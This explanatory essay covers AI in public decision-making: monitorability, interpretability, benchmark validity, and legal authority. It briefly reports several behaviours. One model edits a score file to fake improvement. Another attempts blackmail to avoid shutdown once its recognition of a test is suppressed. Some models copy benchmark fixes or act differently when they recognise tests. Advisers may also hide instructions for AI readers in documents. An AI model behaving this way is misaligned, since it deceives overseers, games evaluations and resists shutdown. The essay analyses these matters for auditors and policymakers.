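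The same company built the model and ran the tests, but it had little to gain from an unfavourable result. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so a model can be harder to monitor without behaving worse. Lower monitorability does leave outsiders with less evidence about how the model behaves. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's chain of thought is still legible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

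### Evidence from inside the model

One alternative is to study the model's internal activity. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a method for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h, for each piece of text. The method, called the Jacobian lens, turns that list into words:

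lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

J is the average effect of a small change in h on the model's last layer, at the same point in the text or later, measured over a thousand sample texts. W converts the result into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The entries with the highest probabilities show what the model is disposed to write, even if it never writes them.

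In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. Someone reading only the finished file would have seen a better score, but the lens showed the word "manipulation" while the model typed the false values.

A word in the lens might be a by-product that doesn't affect the decision, so the researchers also removed some of the patterns. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs with those patterns in place, and in 13 when they were removed. Its good behaviour was therefore partly caused by recognising that the scenario was artificial.

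An auditor could try the same with birthplace. Finding a country's name in the lens would prove little, because the model has just read it in the file. But if removing that pattern changed the decisions, the auditor would have evidence that birthplace mattered, whatever reasons the model gave.

The method works best for concepts that fit in a single word or word fragment, and Gurnee and colleagues think it captures only part of what the model holds in this form. They also found that a model can do a lot of automatic processing without holding concepts in this form. Anthropic's summary gives speaking fluently and recalling simple facts as examples. A bias absorbed from millions of texts may be just as automatic, so finding nothing suspicious with the lens would be weak evidence that a decision was fair.

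Such tools also may not carry over from one kind of case to another. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that access to a model's internal activity helped detect when the model had relied on a hint. The detection carried over to new data in mathematics but not in question answering. A public body would also need access to the model's internals, which it wouldn't have if it only sent text to a supplier's computers.

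### People rationalise too

Supporters of AI decisions can reply that people don't know or state their real reasons either, and psychologists have good evidence for this. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who judged four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but when asked, nearly all denied that position had affected them. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the swap, and many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

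Judges' written reasons can also leave out something that influenced their decision, which researchers would call unfaithful if a model did it. In Spamann and Kloehn's experiment with a war-crimes appeal, the defendant's character influenced the judges, but their written reasons left it out and discussed precedent and policy.

The reply's second step is that a decision should be judged only by its public reasons, however the decision-maker reached it. Mathematicians treat proofs this way, accepting a proof if every step is valid, however someone found it.

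This works well when a reviewer can check every step of a decision. Suppose a scheme has an income limit of £1,500 a month and a model refuses a claimant whose payslips show £1,620. A reviewer can check the payslips, the limit and the comparison. If all three are right, she isn't entitled, whether or not her surname also influenced the model. The reviewer should check awards as well as refusals, because a model that overlooked excess income only for claimants with familiar surnames would still give correct reasons to everyone it refused.

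The reply fails when the rule leaves room for discretion. Suppose a claimant missed a 30-day deadline after spending three days in hospital, and the tribunal may accept a late appeal for a "good reason". A reviewer can check the hospital record, but reasonable officials may disagree about whether three days is enough. A model could write an acceptable justification for either answer, much as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the debt ratio. Every letter could then pass review even if one group of claimants lost more often than another.

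Human discretion has the same weakness, so this is not in itself a reason to prefer people. A model is easier to check in one respect, because an office can give it the same file twice with one fact changed, while a judge would remember the first copy. But having to write reasons may restrain people more, since in Katz and Zamir's experiments it affected people more than it affected models. A claimant who has only her own letter can't detect a bias that shows up only across many cases, so the office would have to look for it.

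## Why a test score may not hold in a particular deployment

A benefits office that checks its own cases for bias is testing the system it uses. Most buyers start with a score that someone else measured on other tasks, often with another version of the model. They have to make several assumptions to conclude from "this model scored 90%" that "this system is fit to decide our appeals".

Exam boards face the same problem when they use a test to decide who may practise medicine. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argued that a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. Only a particular use of its scores can be valid, and whoever proposes the use should state each inference it depends on and find evidence for it. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain Kane's four inferences for tests of health professionals. For a system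 that decides disability appeals, they would be:

1. Scoring: the marks accurately record how well the system did on each test case.
2. Generalisation: the total reflects how it would do on other cases of the same kind.
3. Extrapolation: performance in the test reflects performance in the tribunal's real work.
4. Decision: that performance is a good enough reason to give the system the job, at a stated grade of power.

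Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for weak evidence for another. Cook and Hatala also point out that calling a test "validated" means only that somebody collected evidence, which may have been unfavourable.

### Broken questions and leaked answers

Two audits of programming benchmarks show that scoring can fail badly, even though it seems the safest of these inferences because a program usually does the marking. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and it succeeds if its own repair passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after three engineers checked each problem.

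OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, in which engineers examined 138 problems that o3, an older model, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone. In one problem, the hidden tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report didn't mention, so a correct repair that used another name failed. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark (82 problems), so a model with no inside knowledge would have struggled to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

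Every model OpenAI probed had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's reference number, reproduced details of the official fix, including the line numbers. This exposure raised scores while the flawed tests lowered them, so nobody can recover the true figure by adding or subtracting a few points.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that pass rates on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who audited the whole set,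 puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The estimates may differ partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are so lax that an incomplete repair passes.

Roughly 30% of the tasks are broken, so the 80.3% score must include passes on some of them. Lax tests probably explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a company blog post, reports that the coding-software maker Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the records and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

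These numbers are second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model, though that model's score reportedly fell by a similar amount. If they are right, looked-up repairs accounted for about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14 points. Opus 4.8 could apparently write most of those repairs when it couldn't look them up, but nobody could have known that from the original score. A tribunal that tested a system on published appeals would have the same difficulty, because the model might have read the outcomes in training or found them in the case-law database.

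Cursor changed only what the model could access, so the fall also shows how much a score depends on the set-up, as Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores did. Hardware may matter too, so *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, documents the computing resources behind its results. The Center's staff also checked their set-up by reproducing the results reported for GPT-5.4. A tribunal could ask for a similar check, in which an outsider tries to reproduce the supplier's score by following the supplier's instructions.

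Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applied Kane's four inferences to a capability scale built for tracking the price of AI services. The scoring inference failed because six of the nine anchors the study could test (the measures that tie the scale together) behaved differently for models released in different years. Leaving out the suspect anchors kept the models in the same order but changed the distances between them. A ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing between suppliers, but a tribunal also needs to know how often the top-ranked model is wrong.

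### What the questions measure

Suppose every mark is correct. The error rate on a test of n cases is then:

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the system's decision on case i, yᵢ is the right decision, and ℓ is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The tribunal wants to know R, the average error over all the cases it might receive. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together make R̂ a good estimate of R. The test cases must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be drawn independently from the same population as the future cases, and there must be enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, but they usually require a larger sample.

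Few AI benchmarks choose their questions at random. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and at least 27% relied partly on whatever material was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model handles harder numbers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

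A supplier usually wants to claim that its system can reason, as well as that it succeeds on similar questions. The claim about reasoning needs *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why a high score alone can't establish that a system can reason. A model that does well on a legal benchmark may have general legal reasoning, or it may only be good at answering questions that come with the relevant text, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three explanations fit the same score, but they lead to different predictions when a judge asks for a memo that requires finding the current law. More questions of the original kind may never show which explanation is right.

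Benchmark designers often don't establish whether a score will hold in deployment. In Bean and colleagues' review, 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only about half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers papers up to 2024, and the reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. Newer tests such as GDPval base their tasks on professionals' own work, which answers part of the criticism.

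Researchers can check construct validity by comparing tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria from psychology. Tests of the same ability should agree (*convergent validity*), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If four mathematics benchmarks ranked models in four unrelated ways, they couldn't all be measuring mathematical reasoning.

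But agreement between tests is easy to misread when the test takers are models. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Krakauer points out a similar pattern in models, since developers design each one to improve on the last. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate just because later models do better on both. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers tune them to known benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* judged that its scale passed on extrapolation partly because capability rose with release date, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across 757 models. That correlation is weak support for any particular use, although the scale also tracked two external criteria.

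Exams written for people rarely include the same question in several wordings, because examiners can assume that a person who understands one version understands the others. Bean and colleagues note that models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so these exams can miss a difficulty that matters a great deal for models. The difficulty could arise in disability appeals, where appellants describe the same disability in hundreds of ways. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each ability with several kinds of task and response format, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores.

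### Models that recognise a test

Generalising from a test score also assumes that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed signs of test awareness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers had suppressed its recognition that the scenario was artificial. Both findings make this assumption look unsafe.

The effect on a score depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose a model hides an obstacle from its user in 2% of cases when it recognises a test and in 10% when it doesn't, and it recognises 80% of the test files as tests. The measured rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, the rate in use will be 10%, nearly three times as high. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a tribunal's files.

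Recognising that it is being tested probably affects a model's conduct more than its skill. The model may report its failures more carefully, but it won't know any more benefits law. Test recognition is therefore less of a reason to doubt a high score for legal accuracy than a clean record for honesty. A test is also easier to recognise if it uses neat files with invented names instead of the tribunal's ordinary post.

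### What changes at the tribunal

Extrapolation takes the score out of the test and into the institution. Reynolds argues that people often join up studies that don't meet. A benchmark measures a model's answers, a product trial measures the output of a model with tools, and another study measures the work after a lawyer has checked it. All three can be sound and still not support a claim about the tribunal. He proposes checking whether neighbouring studies match in system, population, conditions, outcome and period. Here is how an invented supplier's test might compare with a tribunal's use of the product:

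| | Supplier's test | Tribunal's use |
|---|---|---|
| System | Highest effort setting | Cheaper setting, with the tribunal's own database |
| Population | Published English-language appeals | Every appeal lodged, some in translation |
| Conditions | Complete files | Missing pages, and parties who know a machine will read them |
| Outcome | Same result as the judge | Correct result, with reasons that survive an appeal |
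| Period | Last year's law | This year's law and model |

A difference in any row could make the inference from test score to deployment wrong. Local law is an obvious risk, since a model's training data may include far more about a large country's disability rules than a small country's, and the two countries can use the same words for different legal tests. Translation could also introduce errors, such as turning an appellant's phrase for "on a bad day" into "usually".

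A system's accuracy can fall when more of its files are incomplete, even if the system itself hasn't changed. For example, a system might decide 95% of complete files correctly but only 70% of incomplete ones. If nine in ten test files are complete, it scores 92.5%. At a tribunal where only half are complete, it would be right 82.5% of the time. If the supplier reported accuracy separately for the two kinds of file, the tribunal could calculate this itself. Reynolds also points out that averages can hide differences that a later user needs to know about.

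The parties will also adapt to the system. An adviser with several hundred clients can notice that appeals mentioning a distance in metres succeed more often, and add one to every letter. A dishonest adviser might hide instructions to the system in a document, in text that a human reader wouldn't see. Files from before the system's appointment contain none of these changes, so even a perfect random sample of them won't represent the cases the system will face. People without advisers will go on writing as before, and may be at a greater disadvantage to those who have them.

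When the law changes, a tribunal often has to apply the old rules to some appeals and the new rules to others for a time, depending on the date of the original refusal. A test on last year's cases can't show whether a system chooses the right version. Scores can fall even between one year's questions and the next, as GPT-4.1's did by about 14 points on the Polish procurement exam. Part of that fall is probably because the team had picked the search software that did best on the old questions, which inflated the earlier score.

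Suppliers can also update a model without changing the product's name. Suppose an update raises the share of appeals the model decides correctly from 90% to 92%. If the old and new versions never get the same appeal wrong, they will disagree on 18% of appeals. Two people with identical files could get opposite results a week apart, and the tribunal wouldn't know why unless the supplier had told it about the update.

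OpenAI's data on its own research comes closest to directly measuring the fall in performance from benchmark to workplace. Agents succeeded less often than benchmark horizons implied, even though the company using them had also built them. Reynolds also cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues of legal research tools that vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. This shows that an inference from a product's design was wrong, but the evaluation didn't compare a benchmark score with performance in lawyers' daily use, so it can't be used to estimate how large a fall to expect.

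A tribunal that tests a system on its own cases may hardly need the benchmark. Reynolds notes that a local study can replace a general score without extending it to the local setting, and the score is then mainly useful for drawing up a shortlist. The tribunal would still depend on the supplier for some of the evidence, because only the supplier knows what data the model was trained on and when the model changed.

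### Decisions without an answer key

Even an accurate prediction of performance isn't enough to decide whether to appoint the system. Cook and Hatala compare this with the prostate-specific antigen test, a blood test that is reliable and strongly associated with cancer. Doctors stopped widely recommending it for screening because it led to unnecessary biopsies and treatment, but the test is still useful for following patients after prostate cancer treatment. Similarly, a system's accuracy might justify letting it draft decisions but not make them.

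Calculating the error rate R̂ requires a right answer, y, for every case, and many governance decisions have no agreed right answer. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the response with a stored answer. That method suits tasks with an agreed answer, so benchmark results are most informative about work where a public body could check the answer anyway.

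Sometimes nobody ever finds out what the right answer was. A procurement official who rejects a bid never learns how well that bidder would have done the job. If the winning firm performs adequately, the choice looks sound, even if a rejected firm would have done better for less money. A test that scored a system on the performance of winning bidders would miss every mistake of this kind.

In other cases experts disagree about the right answer. For example, they may disagree about whether three days in hospital excuse a late appeal. A panel of senior judges can supply an answer to score against, but the score then measures agreement with that panel. Suppose two equally good panels would agree on 80% of such appeals. A system that agreed with one of them 80% of the time would be doing as well as the other panel. If it agreed 95% of the time, it might have learned the first panel's habits without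 deciding appeals any better.

When a minister chooses between funding hospitals and cutting taxes, there is no correct answer to score a system against. Researchers can test whether the system gets the costs right and whether it mentions the people who would lose. But they can't score the choice itself without first deciding how much each group's interests should count, and in a democracy voters give that decision to the minister.

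### One mistake across a thousand cases

The decision to appoint also depends on how errors are distributed, which an accuracy score leaves out. Suppose n officials set weekly payments, and each has a personal tendency to pay too much or too little, with a standard deviation of σ. If ρ is the correlation between any two officials' tendencies and they have equal caseloads, the standard deviation of the office's average error is:

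σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 40 officials and a σ of £20, the result is about £3 if their tendencies are unrelated. It rises to about £9 if ρ is 0.2, which shared training might cause. One system making every decision is like 40 officials with a ρ of 1, so the result stays at £20. Human errors therefore cancel only in part, and only in the office's total, which doesn't help a claimant who was underpaid.

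The contrast is sharper for decisions to award or refuse. If a new rule affects 1,000 claims, split evenly among 40 officials who each have an independent 10% chance of misreading it, then on average four officials will misread it and 100 claims will be decided wrongly. There is practically no chance of 500 or more errors. A single system with the same 10% chance of misreading the rule also gets 100 claims wrong on average, but the actual number will be either none or all 1,000. An office that could handle 100 mistaken refusals and the resulting appeals might not cope with 1,000.

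Repetition also has an advantage. The office can ask the system about the new rule before it takes effect and, if the reading is wrong, correct it once for all 1,000 claims. Retraining 40 people is slower and less certain. But somebody has to think to ask about that rule, and the dangerous misreadings are likely to be the ones nobody expected.

The same error can also spread between institutions. If a benefits office and the tribunal above it both use systems built on one model, the tribunal may repeat the mistake that the appeal was meant to correct. Reynolds warns of a similar problem with evidence, because studies that share data or a family of models can look independent when they are not. Successful trials of related systems in two cities would therefore be weaker evidence than they seem, since both systems could fail on the same cases.

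## What the law requires of whoever decides

Even if a tribunal had solved these testing problems and knew that its system decided disability appeals more accurately than its judges, the system would have no authority, meaning the legal power to make a binding decision. Competence, the ability to reach the right decision, does not confer that power. A retired judge may know the law better than her successor, but a judgment she writes after retiring binds nobody.

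European human rights law separates the question of whether a judge was lawfully appointed from whether the judge decided correctly. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal "established by law". In 2017 Iceland's justice minister replaced four of the fifteen candidates an expert committee had ranked highest for a new appeal court. One of the replacements sat on an appeal by Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson in a case about driving offences. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights held that Iceland had violated his right to a tribunal established by law, without finding that the judge had decided his appeal wrongly.

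### Where authority comes from

Countries word the requirements differently, but most ask the same things of an official or judge who decides someone's case:

- Somebody with the power to appoint her did so by the proper procedure.
- She decides only what the law allows her to decide.
- She hears both sides and has no stake in the outcome.
- She gives reasons that the losing side can understand and challenge.
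- A higher body can correct her.
- She or her institution answers for a wrong decision, for example by explaining it, paying damages or, in serious cases, removing her.

A better model could write clearer reasons and read every page that both sides submit. But reasoning better would not get it appointed, and it would still have no job to lose and no money to pay damages.

A legislature can supply the missing authority. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions on the minister's behalf, provided an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament gave computers this authority long before any of them could interpret a medical report. The section doesn't cover the independent tribunals that hear appeals against those decisions.

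Without such a law, a machine's output may not count as a decision. In 2018 Australia's Federal Court considered a computer-generated letter from the tax office that seemed to let a Mr Pintarich clear his debt, including interest, with a lump sum. He paid it, and the office later asked for more interest. The judges held by two to one that the office had never decided to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. Mr Pintarich therefore bore the cost of the office's mistake.

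### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies some uses of AI in courts and benefits offices as high-risk rather than banning AI from them. It sets conditions for the organisations that supply and use these systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. For courts, it covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and other ways of settling disputes out of court. For public services, it covers systems that authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

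The annex also lists asylum applications, but not public procurement, drafting regulations or advising ministers. It mostly covers decisions about identifiable people. A system that helps a minister cut a disability benefit for everyone may therefore not be high-risk, even though one that helps refuse a single claim is.

The law makes an exception for systems on the list that don't pose a significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. Software that only checks whether an appeal arrived in time could qualify. But a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

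Article 14 deals with human oversight. A supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
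- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules do not require a person to make every decision. A benefits system could decide claims by itself and still comply with Article 14 if trained staff could monitor it and reverse its decisions. Compliance would not guarantee that staff caught its mistakes in practice.

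For courts, the Act's introductory text goes further. Recital 61 says that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that humans must make the final decisions. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they don't create duties by themselves. National constitutions are often a firmer barrier to replacing judges with AI. Germany's Basic Law, for instance, entrusts judicial power to judges.

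The Act places its duties on people and organisations, never on the system, and they keep those duties whatever title they give the software. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which defines a "provider" as a person or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A tribunal that buys a finished product is normally a deployer, while a ministry that builds one for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

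### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the second recital of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing systems were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

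If a public authority's system is in service before the new rules apply, and nobody significantly changes its design afterwards, its provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A benefits office that starts using a system on 1 December 2027 could therefore have two years and eight months to meet the requirements, while an office that starts a day later must meet them immediately.

This gives authorities a reason to buy early and then avoid major changes. Small repairs probably wouldn't end the extra time, but replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change and end it, even if the new model made fewer mistakes.

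One amendment that matters for testing is a new Article 4a, which lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. They may do this only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Deployers may do the same if the possible bias threatens people's safety or fundamental rights, or could cause unlawful discrimination. But the article doesn't require deployers to look for bias, so an office could choose not to check whether its system disfavours a religious minority without breaching the article.

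Under the Act's AI literacy rule, providers and deployers must support their staff in learning about AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement for competent overseers is among the rules that now start in December 2027.

### Decisions without meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A public body will usually need the second exception, so it must find a statute that authorises the automated decision.

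Disability benefit files contain health data. Even when an exception applies, Article 22 bars such decisions from relying on that data unless the person has explicitly agreed or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the office must protect the person's rights. Consent is a poor basis, since someone who needs the money can hardly refuse.

An office might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision as one made without "meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone may not be enough. In a related 2023 case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered Schufa, Germany's main credit agency. Schufa calculated a score for the probability that a customer would repay a loan, and the bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that calculating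 the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

The ruling concerned private lending, but the wording of Article 22 covers public bodies too. If officials refuse nearly all the disability claims that a system labels "likely ineligible", a court could find that the label was the decision. The legal protection for people facing automated decisions could then apply, even though the system formally had only the power to advise.

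In February 2025 the Court ruled on what a person can learn about such a decision. In the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. If it objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

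The Court added that providing a complex formula wouldn't be enough, since few people could understand it. It might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a disability claimant could be told that the system would have made the award if the report had put her walking distance at 40 metres instead of 60. An office could produce such an explanation by running the file again with one fact changed. Asking a language model for its reasons would be easier, but its answer may not describe the procedure it actually applied.

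In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) identifies three central rulings from 2023 and 2025 that limited credit agencies' use of data and strengthened people's right to information. National courts are still working out how much agencies must disclose. In late September 2026, four cases about Schufa's scores were pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

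### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government links the degree of human involvement to the possible harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using one, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. The score puts the system in one of four levels:

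| Level | Score | Likely effects | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may make it |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may make it |
| III | 51–75% | High and difficult to reverse | A person must make it |
| IV | Over 75% | Very high and irreversible | A person must make it |

The directive also requires departments to tell people that a system is involved, explain its decisions and provide a way to challenge them. More harmful systems need closer expert review and more detailed explanations.

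The scale is more practical than a single rule for every decision, but much depends on the scoring. Departments earn credit for safeguards such as consulting affected groups and testing data for bias. If they earn at least 80% of the available credit, their impact score is reduced by 15%. A disability system with a score of 55% is in Level III, but with enough safeguards it drops to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The safeguards may make wrongful refusals less likely, but a wrongful refusal still does the same harm.

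The directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees public administration, not a statute. It governs how departments use their existing powers but can't grant new powers to a system.

### Who may sit on a board

Company law is often more direct. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person (a human being). German law requires the same of members of the management and supervisory boards of stock corporations. Britain requires at least one human director but allows another company to hold a further seat. An AI system couldn't hold such a seat because it isn't a company or any other legal person.

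Directors may take advice from an AI system, but British law requires them to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care. A director who voted as the software recommended every time, without reading the papers, could breach both duties. If an investment she approved this way failed, the company could sue her but not the software.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has given an AI system, Diella, the grandest title so far. Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. The cabinet reported 972,000 interactions by that September, in a description reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. About 36,000 documents from the portal carried Diella's digital seal.

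In September 2025 the president issued two decrees, one appointing Edi Rama as prime minister and the other appointing his cabinet. Both also made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, the "virtual minister" for artificial intelligence, but gave Diella itself no power.

Albania's parliament backed the new government with 82 votes out of 140. Diella, the AI minister, appeared there as an avatar in a video with the message that it would help people, not replace them. Dnews' *Αλβανία* reports that the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional because Diella was neither human nor an Albanian citizen. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* reports that opposition politicians also asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud. Prime Minister Rama said that the government was delegating only fast data processing, not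 final decisions, but he also promised tenders "100% free of corruption".

Accounts conflict on whether Diella handles procurement. Public Finance's *Machinery of government* (2026) reported in January that responsibilities for procurement had been "gradually transferred" to Diella since September. In the same article, a consultant from the accounting firm EY described Diella as decision support and said that it "doesn't really have agency". The cabinet's description of Diella's mission mentions digitising documents and bringing AI into important sectors, but not procurement. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, reports that the economy minister aimed to introduce AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, but doesn't mention Diella.

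The accounts are easiest to reconcile if Diella is meant to handle procurement but has not yet done most of that work. None of them names a tender that Diella has assessed. Some data processing may already happen out of public view, but the claim that an AI minister awards Albania's public contracts has no good support.

Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors have since put the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that designed Diella, under house arrest, El País reports. The allegations in the case range from rigging tenders to kidnapping and intimidating a technology businessman to make him withdraw from a tender. El País doesn't report any convictions, or any evidence that someone tampered with Diella.

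The case still exposes a weakness in Rama's argument for Diella. He has called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard to keep dealings fair because everybody knows somebody. Although Diella has no relatives or friends to favour, the people who choose its data and instructions do. A dishonest administrator could favour a company by changing one eligibility rule, and the result might look more neutral than an official's decision.

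### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees about Diella. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the judges considered the AI question unprecedented.

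Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) gives the fullest account of the court's reasoning. The decrees addressed one person, the prime minister, and set no general rules, so the court couldn't review them as it would a law. The members of parliament couldn't bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they hadn't identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. The constitutional rules on who may be a minister didn't apply, because the decrees hadn't made Diella a member of the cabinet.

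The court described Diella as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. According to passages of the judgment in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), Diella isn't a ministry either, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. The opposition had argued that Diella couldn't be a minister, but the court rejected its challenge partly because it found that Diella wasn't one.

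The court held only that it couldn't examine the decrees on the grounds the opposition had raised. As ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out, this doesn't establish that the arrangement is constitutional. The court still set out limits on public bodies' use of AI. A technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power. Its use needs a clear legal basis, especially where it may affect people's rights. It also needs human oversight, protection against bias and a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated the data. Responsibility always stays with the body or official given the power by law.

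Suppose Diella marked a construction firm as ineligible for a public contract and an official excluded the firm without checking. On the court's reasoning, the exclusion would be the official's act, so the firm could challenge it in the usual way and the official couldn't blame the software. If no official had acted, it is hard to see what would give the exclusion legal force.

It is less certain how strongly the limits bind future governments, because the court could have rejected the request without most of them. One judge agreed with the result but objected that the majority had gone beyond what the parties asked. The judge thought the request could be rejected just because the decrees addressed an individual, and that the wider discussion might prevent people from bringing some of these questions to court later.

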